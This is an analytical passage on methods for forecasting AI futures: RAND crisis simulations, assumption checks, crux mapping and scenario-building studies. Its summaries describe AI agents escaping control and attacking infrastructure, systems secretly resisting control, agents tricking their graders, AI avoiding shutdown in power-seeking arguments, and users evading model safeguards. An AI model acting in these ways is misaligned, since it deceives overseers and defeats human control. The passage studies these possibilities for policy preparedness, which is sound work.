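Virmajoki and Laakkonen's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The bomb arrived at the end of a world war, and the Soviet Union's bomb then led to an arms race between two blocs. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if several countries had built the bomb in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression and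 the rise of totalitarian governments. Germany or Japan might have used it for conquest, or fear of it might have prevented the Second World War. Even with a perfect description of the bomb, a forecaster in 1930 could not have known which outcome to expect.

The example shows that social conditions can matter enormously, but it also reveals a difficulty with the method, because the bomb's date depended on those conditions. The United States paid for the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and a government in the Depression might not have found the money. Some combinations of technology and society are therefore much less plausible than others. The same applies when Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would happen if an AI breakthrough came during a global economic crisis, or if one country or company controlled AI development. A crisis, for example, would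 cut the investment that makes a breakthrough likely.

They give a smaller example that is easier to check. Software that groups research papers by content could show biologists and engineers that they are working on the same problem. This might start new projects in a university that rewards work across disciplines, but it would achieve little in one where departments keep to themselves.

### Rehearsing a response

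Some assumptions about people are hard to notice until someone has to make a decision. In a role-play, participants act as officials or company leaders during an imagined crisis, and the organisers record what they decide and ask for. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compares role-play with other ways of studying AI's future, such as fiction, surveys and trend data. Role-play lets people with different expertise explore a future together, but gaps in their knowledge can derail the discussion, and much depends on the facilitator. Avin saw an unmet need for games that were both realistic and engaging, which led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and companies developing AI.

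The research institute RAND runs a series of simulations called "Day After AGI", and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of them. Each lasts two hours and needs no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a version in which 10 to 16 players form a committee of senior American security officials and recommend to the president how to respond. They first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories.

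The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI agent that had escaped control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not prepare for a conflict with China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. A forecast about escaped AI agents therefore needs to include an assumption about how quickly people will identify the cause, because a government that guesses wrongly may spend the first week confronting a country whose help it needs.

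Players also doubted that the government could shut down only the infected machines. It did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and it would need help from the companies that made and ran them, including foreign companies. A scenario in which officials "switch off the affected systems" assumes they have already solved these problems. In two of the four runs, players discussed how the public would react, including whether people might act against the AI themselves.

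*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another exercise. Players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage, and those who thought it would were ready to bypass normal government procedures. All of them had the same information about the technology, so a forecast of the government's response would also need an assumption about which of these people would be involved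 in the decision.

That makes the choice of players important. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was all officials, while another had 11 analysts and one official. RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, and added people who had shown an interest in AI or whom its own experts recommended. People who accept such an invitation probably take AGI more seriously than the average official. The share of players who favour a response is therefore not an estimate of how likely a real government is to choose it.

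The rules also include the designers' assumptions. The events take place 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world with today's politics and technical weaknesses. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control, so every group faced an escaped AI that had unknown motives and did not communicate. The players called for faster attribution partly because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity in the first half. The players' finding that different attackers would require incompatible responses is more informative, because they worked it out for themselves.

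The exercises also cannot show whether a response would succeed. The organisers write the second half in advance, and nobody plays the AI, so it cannot adapt to what the committee does. The players also know that no one will die if they are wrong, and they never have to get a reluctant ministry to carry out an order. Girven, who works on the series, describes its goal as preparedness rather than prediction. The reports therefore list things to build or plan. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early warning.

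A committee of security officials also leaves out most of the people whose responses matter. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) starts from the premise that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time, and uses interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do. Even so, a security official's idea of how the public will react to a cyberattack is an assumption, and playing the game with more officials will not test it.

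## Finding and writing down unstated assumptions

The officials in RAND's exercises noticed some of their assumptions only when they had to choose a response. A forecaster can often find unstated assumptions more easily by going through a text and asking what else would have to be true. Intelligence analysts do this with judgements, military planners with plans, and AI researchers with disagreements.

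### A forecast about AI tutors

Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, report that American agencies turned increasingly to formal methods after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. One of these methods is the *key assumptions check*. An online summary, *Key Assumptions Check*, gives four steps:

1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
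2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that must be true, and note what information would overturn them.

The summary's example is the 2002 search for the Washington sniper. Investigators assumed that he was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. These assumptions deserve different degrees of confidence. A credible witness had seen a white van, for instance, but the suburbs had more than 70,000 of them. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The summary applies the check with hindsight, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it would have helped at the time.

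The second and third steps might produce the list below for this invented forecast: "By 2032, AI tutors will halve the gap in mathematics results between richer and poorer pupils, because every pupil will have a patient tutor at home."

| Premise | Type | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor rarely makes mistakes in school mathematics | Capability | It solves standard problems but misreads pupils' confused working |
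| It remembers what each pupil has misunderstood | Architecture | Privacy rules make schools delete the records every term |
| It makes pupils think instead of giving them the answer | Motivation | The developer trained it on pupils' ratings, and pupils like answers |
| Every pupil has a device and a quiet place to use it | Response | Schools lend out tablets, but some pupils share a bedroom with two siblings |
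| Pupils keep using it after the first few weeks | Response | Only pupils whose parents insist keep going |
| Schools keep their mathematics teachers | Response | Schools cut lessons to pay for the tutor |
| Poorer pupils gain more than richer pupils | Response | Richer pupils use the tutor for more hours |
| The 2032 examination tests the same skills as today's | Response | Examiners drop the topics that AI does well |

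The forecast depends on an easily missed premise, that poorer pupils will gain more from the tutor than richer ones. Suppose the gap between their results is 20 points. If the tutor raises everyone's results by 10 points, the gap is still 20. It halves only if poorer pupils gain 10 points more than richer ones, and giving every pupil a tutor is no reason to expect that.

The fourth step is to shorten the list by removing premises the forecast doesn't need. A tutor with no long-term memory might still help enough, so the premise about memory can go. The stated reason can go too, because the gap could halve even if some pupils had no tutor. The gap might even shrink faster if only poorer pupils had one.

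People who have worked on a forecast for months have trouble finding its unstated assumptions on their own. Another guide, also called *Key Assumptions Check*, recommends bringing in outsiders and then sorting the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. Language models can help list assumptions. The summary with the sniper example describes a trial in which Scott Roberts had GPT-4 read a report on North Korean IT workers. GPT-4 found about 30 assumptions of "varying quality", but it often missed evidence for them elsewhere in the report because the software gave it the text in pieces.

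There is little evidence that such checks make judgements more accurate. Artner and colleagues found that the agencies had hardly evaluated their techniques, and they cite only a few studies, mostly of other methods. In one pair of experiments, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. Some academic studies found that appointing a devil's advocate could make people more confident in the view they already preferred. A key assumptions check might have the same effect if a team treats it as a formality. In RAND's own small sample, intelligence publications that used structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes, but this may be because more thorough analysts are more likely to use them.

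### What a plan depends on

RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army, whose planners had relied on extrapolating trends until the end of the Cold War made that much harder. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call an assumption important if its failure would force the organisation to change its plans significantly. By this definition, the Army's assumption that it would fight alongside other countries' forces was not important. The Army had spent heavily preparing for this, but it would operate in much the same way alone. Dewar's later book of the same name uses the term "load-bearing" instead.

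In the first of the method's five steps, planners look for assumptions, and the best place to look is where the plan makes a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is more revealing than "we will produce the highest quality soldiers", because no army would choose to produce bad ones. The planners then ask what the world must be like for the choice to be right. Omissions are also informative. If planners rely on long-range weapons and never discuss what to do if they prove ineffective, they are assuming that the weapons will work. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions in one Army doctrine, eight of them unstated.

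Next, the planners ask which assumptions a plausible event could break within the period the plan covers. Experts tend to answer with what they think *will* happen rather than what *could*. To avoid this, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's role in it. Their questions, such as whether the United Nations could now enforce its own sanctions, showed which changes they thought would matter.

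The third step is to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that indicate a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues wanted a signpost for the possibility that the United Nations would replace the United States as the world's policeman, but could not find a single event that would show that this had happened. Even several UN interventions in a row would be only partial evidence.

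The last two steps are to plan *shaping actions*, which are meant to keep an assumption true (or to make it fail, if that would be better), and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date, repairing an unreliable car is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

Suppose an education ministry plans to end small-group tuition because it believes the tutor forecast. A useful signpost would be first-year records showing that richer pupils use the tutor for twice as many hours as poorer ones. The ministry could timetable tutor sessions during the school day as a shaping action, and keep small-group tuition in some districts as a hedge.

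In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that the assumptions behind long timelines would need revision if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if they substantially automated more than half of AI research. By Dewar's standards, the software condition is the better signpost because outsiders can test it. For the research condition, people can argue about what "substantially" means, and the figures would come largely from AI companies.

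The evidence for assumption-based planning comes mostly from its developers. Dewar describes a manufacturer that took continued economic growth for granted in its plans in late 2000. Its head of planning seemed surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out, and the market declined before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented.

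### Mapping a disagreement

When two forecasters disagree, they can compare their lists of premises and look for cruxes, which are disputed premises that would change at least one forecast if resolved. Suppose one forecaster expects AI tutors to halve the gap in results between richer and poorer pupils, and another expects them to widen it. Whether poorer pupils will gain more from the tutors is probably a crux. The forecasters may also disagree about how often the tutors make mistakes, but that isn't a crux if neither would change her forecast on learning the true error rate.

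*Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (2019), by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, maps disputed hypotheses about advanced AI across the whole alignment field, with arrows showing how accepting or rejecting one affects others. One part covers whether advanced AI will consist of agents or of services like those Drexler describes. Readers can find where they disagree with another researcher and follow the arrows to see which later disagreements result.

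In a 2022 report, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project extended the diagram. Its model covers routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of takeoff, the goals systems might acquire in training, and ways people could lose control of AI. The project built the model in software that accepts probabilities, so users can change an answer and see what else it affects.

A map drawn from existing debates contains mainly premises that somebody has already disputed. If both forecasters take for granted that the mathematics examination will stay the same, comparing their views won't expose that assumption. A key assumptions check might reveal it, especially if an examiner takes part.

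In their review, Sarma and colleagues reduce the debate about AGI to three cruxes. The *capability crux* is whether current methods can reach AGI by scaling or need a new architecture. The *diffusion crux* is how quickly AI will transform the economy and society, and the *takeoff crux* is how quickly AI's capabilities will grow. Because language models largely drafted the review, its claims are worth checking against the original works. The review cites shifts in expected dates from the survey by Grace and colleagues, and these match the survey's results.

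The review explains how different answers to the three questions generate different positions. Four of the views already discussed show how this works.

| View | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Scaled-up language models can automate much of AI research | Matters little at first, since the acceleration happens inside one company | Fast, within months |
| "Economic skeptics" | May expect human-level AI soon | Slow | Can leave this open |
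| Yann LeCun | Language models will not reach human level | Can leave this open | Can leave this open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Strong AGI is not near | Slow | Real-world feedback limits the speed |

People often call everyone in the last three rows a sceptic, but the same evidence would not persuade them all. A language model that clearly matched people at every cognitive task would refute LeCun's view but not an economic sceptic's forecast. Rapid adoption of today's AI across the economy would be evidence against that forecast, but it is compatible with LeCun's view.

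None of the three cruxes concerns the AI systems' motivation. That is reasonable in a review mainly about when AGI will arrive, but two people could agree on all three and still disagree about whether the systems will resist control.

### Assumptions in writing on existential risk

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review titled *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing about existential risk from AI. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024, then narrowed the 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers by removing duplicates and screening first the abstracts and then the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and which material, economic and social conditions it discussed.

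The reviewed papers commonly assumed that AI and humans are competitors. Many measured AI against people, often through the Turing test or games such as chess. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar inner states. One paper, for example, stipulated that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". The reviewers also found models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points, often with little support. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

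The best-known arguments for power-seeking do not depend on AI systems being conscious. Omohundro's chess robot does not need to be aware of death to avoid being switched off, and neither Bostrom's argument nor the theorem by Turner and colleagues requires consciousness. The finding is still a fair criticism of the papers that do rely on consciousness.

They could also say that comparing AI with people is useful because people would have to keep control of it, and that the comparison doesn't require AI to think like a person. Accelerating growth is also no longer an unstated premise in the most detailed scenarios. *AI 2027* has a supplement defending it. Bareis and colleagues could not have included that scenario, because it appeared after their search and they covered only peer-reviewed work. They chose such work for its quality, but noted that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the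 debate. Their sample may therefore leave out the strongest versions of some arguments.

Leaving out social conditions is harder to defend. A philosopher who argues that resources help with almost any goal can ignore who owns the data centres, because her conclusion doesn't depend on it. But someone who predicts that people will lose control by 2035 has to consider social conditions, since owners could withhold computing power or governments could intervene. By Dewar's test, a missing topic is an important assumption only if assuming something different about it would change the conclusion. A defender's reply that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves preparation would be an argument about priorities, and would still require some reason to think the catastrophe plausible.

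### A good list and what it leaves out

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, put their premises in a section called "Scenario Assumptions" before describing three threats to American security: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor who steals a model, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They make five assumptions:

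1. AI progress could accelerate rapidly once AI can do AI research.
2. AI could develop capabilities that endanger national and global security.
3. AI systems could become agents with goals and an internal model of the world.
4. Capabilities could advance faster than methods of control.
5. Developers may be unable to control what AI agents pursue.

Wasil and colleagues list five assumptions with references for each, and readers can disagree with any assumption individually. If all five are false, they write, some of the threats become considerably less likely, but if even some are true, the government should prepare for the associated risks. They do not argue for an exact likelihood. Few scenario authors explain so clearly how their conclusions depend on their premises.

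The list could still be more precise. Nearly every assumption contains "could", which is enough to justify preparation but makes the assumptions hard to disprove, whereas in the loss-of-control story these things actually happen. The list also doesn't show which threats depend on which assumptions. A thief can misuse a stolen model even if the model has no goals of its own, so someone who rejects the third and fifth assumptions should still worry about theft.

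More importantly, all five listed assumptions concern the technology and its developers' ability to steer it, while the loss-of-control story also depends on what people do. In the story, the leading company overwhelmingly wants to stay ahead, and it uses a risky system internally because it fears that a less careful competitor would do so. The public is mostly excited about AI, Congress has taken no major action, and worried employees don't know whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues describe these conditions as background, and a footnote names developers, society and government awareness as variables, but none of this is on the list. If the company stopped when its tests found dangerous capabilities, the emergency might not happen even if all five assumptions were true.

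Their recommendations also depend on premises they leave unstated. They propose regular government interviews with AI companies' employees and a hotline staffed by experts. For these to work, employees must recognise the danger and be willing to report it while there is still time to act, despite loyalty to their employer or fear of losing their jobs. In the story, AI is already speeding up research tenfold before the emergency begins, so the equivalent of two and a half years of ordinary progress could take place between interviews held every three months.

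## Combining assumptions into a set of scenarios

Wasil and colleagues explain what follows if all five of their assumptions are false and if some are true. But five true-or-false assumptions allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and few officials would read 32 scenarios. Authors have to pick a handful, and they often rely on further assumptions to choose them.

### Two axes and four boxes

The simplest way to choose scenarios is to take two important, uncertain questions, give each two opposite answers, and combine the answers into a grid of four scenarios. The ICO's grid is typical, with agents' capability on one axis and their adoption on the other. Readers can remember a grid like this after one look, which helps in a workshop.

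*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also sorts its five scenarios by two variables. The first is whether progress is fast or gradual. The second is whether one dominant actor controls the development of advanced AI or several actors compete.

A grid shows only the assumptions on its axes. In one world in the fast, centralised box, the developer of the firm's contract assistant might know how to make it stop whenever a manager says so, while in another world in the same box, nobody knows how. The manager's experience would be very different in each. If nine true-or-false assumptions matter and a grid displays two of them, each box contains 2⁷ = 128 combinations of the other seven. An author who writes one story for the box also chooses answers for those seven, usually without saying so.

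A single axis can also combine assumptions that need not go together. In the Centre's study, "fast" means that automated research leads to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, while "gradual" means that progress plateaus and narrower systems take over. General-purpose agents that arrive slowly fit neither description. In the Centre's "Big AI" scenario, progress is steady, slower than in the fast scenarios but faster than in the gradual ones.

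The four boxes also look equally plausible, though they may not be. If only one or two companies can afford the data centres that the most capable systems need, fast progress with many competitors would be unlikely, but it gets as much space as each of the other three futures.

### From 25 parameters to 512 combinations

The Centre used its two variables only to present the scenarios. It built them with morphological analysis, which can handle many parameters at once. The Centre for Future Generations describes six steps:

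1. List the parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. The team found 25.
2. Keep those that are as causally independent of each other as possible. Nine remained.
3. Define the values each parameter can take. The team made all nine true or false.
4. Form every combination, which gives 2⁹ = 512.
5. Discard combinations that are inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.
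6. Group the rest into about ten stories.

| Parameter | True if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | Agents reliably complete clearly defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | Agents could make AI research at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
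| Scalable alignment | Somebody knows how to make systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model that took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train |
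| Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, for example of more than $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development |

The thresholds make the parameters testable but hide differences of degree. For example, agents that double the speed of AI research count the same as agents that don't speed it up at all. The alignment parameter leaves out even more. If it is false, the combination doesn't specify which of Kokotajlo's six hypotheses describes the systems' behaviour, and if it is true, somebody knows an alignment method, but a company in a hurry might not use it.

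The second step removed most assumptions about how ordinary people respond. The team classed public backlash as "upstream", meaning it mattered mainly through its effect on other parameters, such as the chance of an international agreement. It classed rapid adoption and job loss as "downstream", meaning they mostly followed from the other parameters. Treating adoption as a consequence of capability and competition is also an assumption about how people respond, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute. The Centre's stories still describe adoption, but the nine parameters offer no way to explore what would happen if the same systems spread more slowly.

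### What the exclusions assume

Checking 512 complete worlds one at a time would take a long time, so the team looked at pairs and triplets of values instead. Nine true-or-false parameters form 36 pairs with four possible combinations each, or 144 combinations in all. Ruling out just one of these combinations removes 128 of the 512 worlds.

The Centre describes four exclusions.

| Excluded combination | Reason given |
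|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less when systems are less capable |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement | Both cannot be true |
| Powerful open-weight models, and inadequate guardrails | The study concentrates on cases of misuse |
| Escalating US-China rivalry, without automated AI research | AI would probably not become a national security priority |

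To count what remains, it helps to divide the nine parameters into groups that the exclusions do not connect. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations, and the first and fourth exclusions leave five. The second exclusion leaves seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement. The third leaves three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails. No exclusion affects useful agents, so both values remain. The total is

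5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

The Centre doesn't give this figure or say whether the four exclusions were the only ones, so the real number may have been lower.

The exclusion about the front-runner is logically valid only if the front-runner is American. An American company cannot be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China, but if a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China is less than a year and both statements are true. The exclusion removes that scenario, which a European planner might want to consider.

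The exclusion about rivalry assumes that governments wait for AI to speed up research before they start to race. But they might start earlier because they expect the speedup. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, for example, China commits $200 billion before anyone claims to have AGI.

The exclusion about alignment is stranger. Taken literally, it removes the world as it was in April 2025, when the Centre finished its scenarios and nobody was known to have either scalable alignment or a threefold speed-up of AI research. Among worlds without that speed-up, it keeps only those where somebody has already solved alignment. The Centre probably meant that it stopped tracking alignment in worlds with weaker systems, which leaves the same count. Its "Plateau" scenario fits that reading, because the agents in it keep learning to trick the software that grades them.

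The Centre's explanation of the open-weight exclusion does not match the pairing it lists. According to the explanation, the team left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse. The listed pairing is open models with inadequate guardrails, which sounds like the misuse case the team wanted to keep. Both readings leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them differ. The Centre says it dropped the harmless version because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because a harmless version is unlikely. The number of scenarios that contain misuse therefore reflects an editorial decision and is not evidence of danger.

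### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The team then worked from the other direction, by asking which kinds of world policymakers most needed to see. One was a contest between the United States and China in which AI research is automated, the American lead is narrow and there is no treaty. Fixing those three values leaves 24 of the 210 combinations. The team then considered whether variations in open-weight models or alignment would change the story enough to matter for decisions. If a variation would not, the team moved it into another scenario.

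Experts prompted two further changes to the set, neither of which came from the 512 combinations. The Centre consulted 20 people from universities, civil society and government, and deliberately invited nobody with a direct industry affiliation. The first draft assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. After reviewers argued that rival states might settle into a long, wary standoff, the Centre wrote both endings. It also gave its "Take-off" scenario a more decentralised ending after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models.

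The published set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The Centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

The paired endings show the effect of one premise more clearly than the five scenarios do, because the endings in each pair share a history until they diverge. In Plateau, a leading company bets everything on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but people get time to adapt. Doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, and cheap local models serve small communities and languages with few speakers. If the run succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, and within months a research collective removes its safeguards. Automated attacks then hit shops and town halls, and crowds protest against the whole AI industry. But the two endings differ in more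 than one premise, because the second also assumes that a company is willing to release the model and that its safeguards fail.

### The same scenarios three years later

The British government has produced two sets of AI scenarios for 2030, and comparing them shows how the meaning of an assumption can change. Officials wrote the first, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit. They grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five broad ones and gave each two extreme outcomes. They called this an "unrealistically binary simplification", but it limited the number of combinations to 32. Checking the outcomes against each other for consistency left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, so a coherent future could still be dropped. Officials deliberately excluded any largely benign future because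 most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which the scenarios leave out.

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science kept the method and all five broad uncertainties, but changed what several of them cover.

| 2023 | 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability | Now includes shortages of computing power and data |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access | Loses those constraints |
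| Safety | Security | Gains malicious use, and judges systems by whether they act as intended |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption | Loses misuse and effects on jobs, and gains the autonomy people grant to AI |
| Part of "use" | Labour displacement | Becomes a separate uncertainty |
| Geopolitical context | Global cooperation | No longer covers cooperation on issues such as climate change |

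Scoring labour displacement separately from adoption matters most for forecasts about work. On the office's scale from 1 to 5, "Augmented Growth" scores 4 for adoption and 2 for labour displacement, while "Transformation Economy" scores 5 and 4. In the 2023 framework, a single score for "use" would have hidden the difference in labour displacement.

The scale changed from safety in 2023 to security in 2026. The safe end required models that followed widely accepted social values, while the secure end requires systems that act as intended and stay under human control. A recruitment tool that discriminates in a way its operator is happy with would not count as safe on the 2023 scale but could count as secure on the 2026 one.

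The scales also changed between 2023 and 2026. At the bottom of the 2023 capability scale, systems answer when called on, under human oversight. In 2026, a score of 1 means systems much more capable than today's. In "Slow Burn", which has that score, AI writes nearly all code. The scores in the next table therefore rank each future only within its own set, and a drop from 3 to 1 does not mean that the office now expects weaker systems.

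| 2023 scenario | Capability | Safety | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | Slow Burn | 1 | 4 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | Take-Off | 5 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Take-Off | 5 | 1 |
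| None | | | Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 |

The 2023 set had two scenarios with the most capable AI, one fairly safe and one not. The office merged them because they overlapped, so the 2026 set has only one such scenario, in which the systems secretly resist control. Because it has no other case to compare, the 2026 set is not evidence that the most advanced AI must be dangerous, though someone who reads it alone might conclude that. The merger also removed the only scenario in which the most capable systems were open to everyone.

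Another gap is that none of the office's five futures combines high capability with low adoption. This follows from its stated general assumption that more capable AI will drive higher adoption, though the office accepts that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could prevent this. The ICO's "Agents in waiting" scenario does combine the two, so a department could use it to test a policy against that possibility.

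### Fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, started from a far larger set of possibilities. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of the transition, who develops advanced AI first and how strong international governance is. Four dimensions have four possible conditions and ten have three, which gives

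4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

(The paper counts 47 conditions, but its lists contain 46, the number that this multiplication requires.)

They then surveyed people at AI companies, universities and risk organisations, as well as members of online forums about AI alignment. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each condition was and 42 for how much impact it would have on society and security. Respondents gave a fast takeoff the highest impact, 88 out of 100, but a likelihood of only 45. They rated systems that seek influence at 84 for impact and 65 for likelihood.

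Kilian and colleagues asked respondents to judge the likelihood of each condition on its own, and described the exercise as ranking rather than prediction. The ratings are therefore not ordinary probabilities. Those for the four speeds of transition add up to 188, even though the speeds are alternatives.

The paper's method for combining conditions is a problem because it gives each pair the average of its two likelihood ratings. For example, human-level AI has a rating of 0.51 and a competitive transition has a rating of 0.55, so the pair scores 0.53. If these ratings were probabilities, the chance of both happening could not exceed that of the less likely one, 0.51, and would be about 0.28 if the two were independent.

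Averaging also ignores whether two conditions fit together. An arms race (0.67) and strong international governance (0.43) average 0.55, while cooperation (0.37) and strong governance average 0.40. Cooperation fits better with strong governance, but that pair scores lower because respondents thought cooperation less likely than an arms race overall.

After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, Kilian and colleagues had 1,120 pairs left. An algorithm sorted these into four groups with similar scores, and they wrote a scenario for each group. "Balancing Act" is a slow transition with widely available, limited AI. In "Accelerating Change", large companies compete while institutions fall behind. "Shadow Intelligent Networks" resembles Drexler's AI services. In "Emergence", the least likely and most dangerous scenario, a centralised programme achieves a fast takeoff. Because the algorithm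 grouped conditions by score, some combinations are odd. In "Accelerating Change", for example, governance and safety standards improve despite fierce competition between blocs of countries.

Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that experts have a poor record of predicting AI, that the dimensions overlap, and that many respondents found the impact questions hard. Ratings varied much more among people with only basic knowledge than among specialists. The ratings also predate ChatGPT, and respondents most often expected advanced AI to be 20 to 40 years away. The framework is still a useful checklist of what a scenario might leave out, but its four futures are weak evidence about which conditions would occur together.

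### Which assumptions support each other

In 2006, the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced *cross-impact balances*, a method that deals with this problem directly. Researchers use it to check whether the rest of a scenario would push each parameter towards the value it has, whereas in morphological analysis they check whether two values can coexist.

Experts judge how strongly each value of one parameter promotes or hinders each value of another, often on a scale from −3 to +3. The balance of a value in a given scenario is the sum of the influences on it from the other parameters' values in that scenario. The scenario is self-consistent if no parameter has another possible value with a higher balance.

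Suppose there are only two parameters, international cooperation on AI (high or low) and the security of AI systems (strong or weak), with these invented judgements:

| Influence of | on strong security | on weak security | on high cooperation | on low cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cooperation | +2 | −2 | | |
| Low cooperation | −2 | +2 | | |
| Strong security | | | +1 | −1 |
| Weak security | | | −1 | +1 |

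The scenario with high cooperation and weak security is inconsistent, because high cooperation gives strong security a balance of +2 and weak security a balance of −2, so security should be strong. The same check rules out low cooperation with strong security. The other two scenarios are consistent. In one, high cooperation and strong security support each other, and in the other, cooperation stays low and security stays weak. A planner would expect the world to settle into one of these two states.

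The Government Office for Science lists relationships of this kind between its uncertainties, giving their direction but not their strength. It says that global safety standards require cooperation, which fits the top half of the table, but also that *weak* security could mobilise cooperation, presumably because accidents frighten governments. If weak security promotes high cooperation (+1) and hinders low cooperation (−1), the bleak scenario is no longer consistent. If strong security also makes governments complacent, so that it favours low cooperation, no scenario is consistent. The situation then cycles, as rivalry weakens security, accidents bring countries together, cooperation restores security, and complacency lets rivalry return. Two forecasters who disagree only about how governments react to accidents could therefore reach different forecasts, one of lasting division and the other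 of an endless cycle.

The sums also allow a weaker judgement than exclusion. Instead of excluding a US-China race without automated research, the Centre could have assigned the lack of automated research an influence of −2 on the race. A narrow lead (+1) and the absence of a treaty (+2) would then outweigh it, and the combination might stay in the set.

This method requires many judgements. The Centre's nine parameters would need 288, since each of the 72 ordered pairs has four cells, and the framework that Kilian and colleagues used would need nearly 2,000. Each judgement is a premise that most readers will never check. A self-consistent scenario may also be unlikely, and an inconsistent one can still happen for a while, for example just after a surprise election result. A few months of instability might matter a great deal for AI, so planners should be slow to discard combinations that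 would not last.

### Sorting futures by how they end

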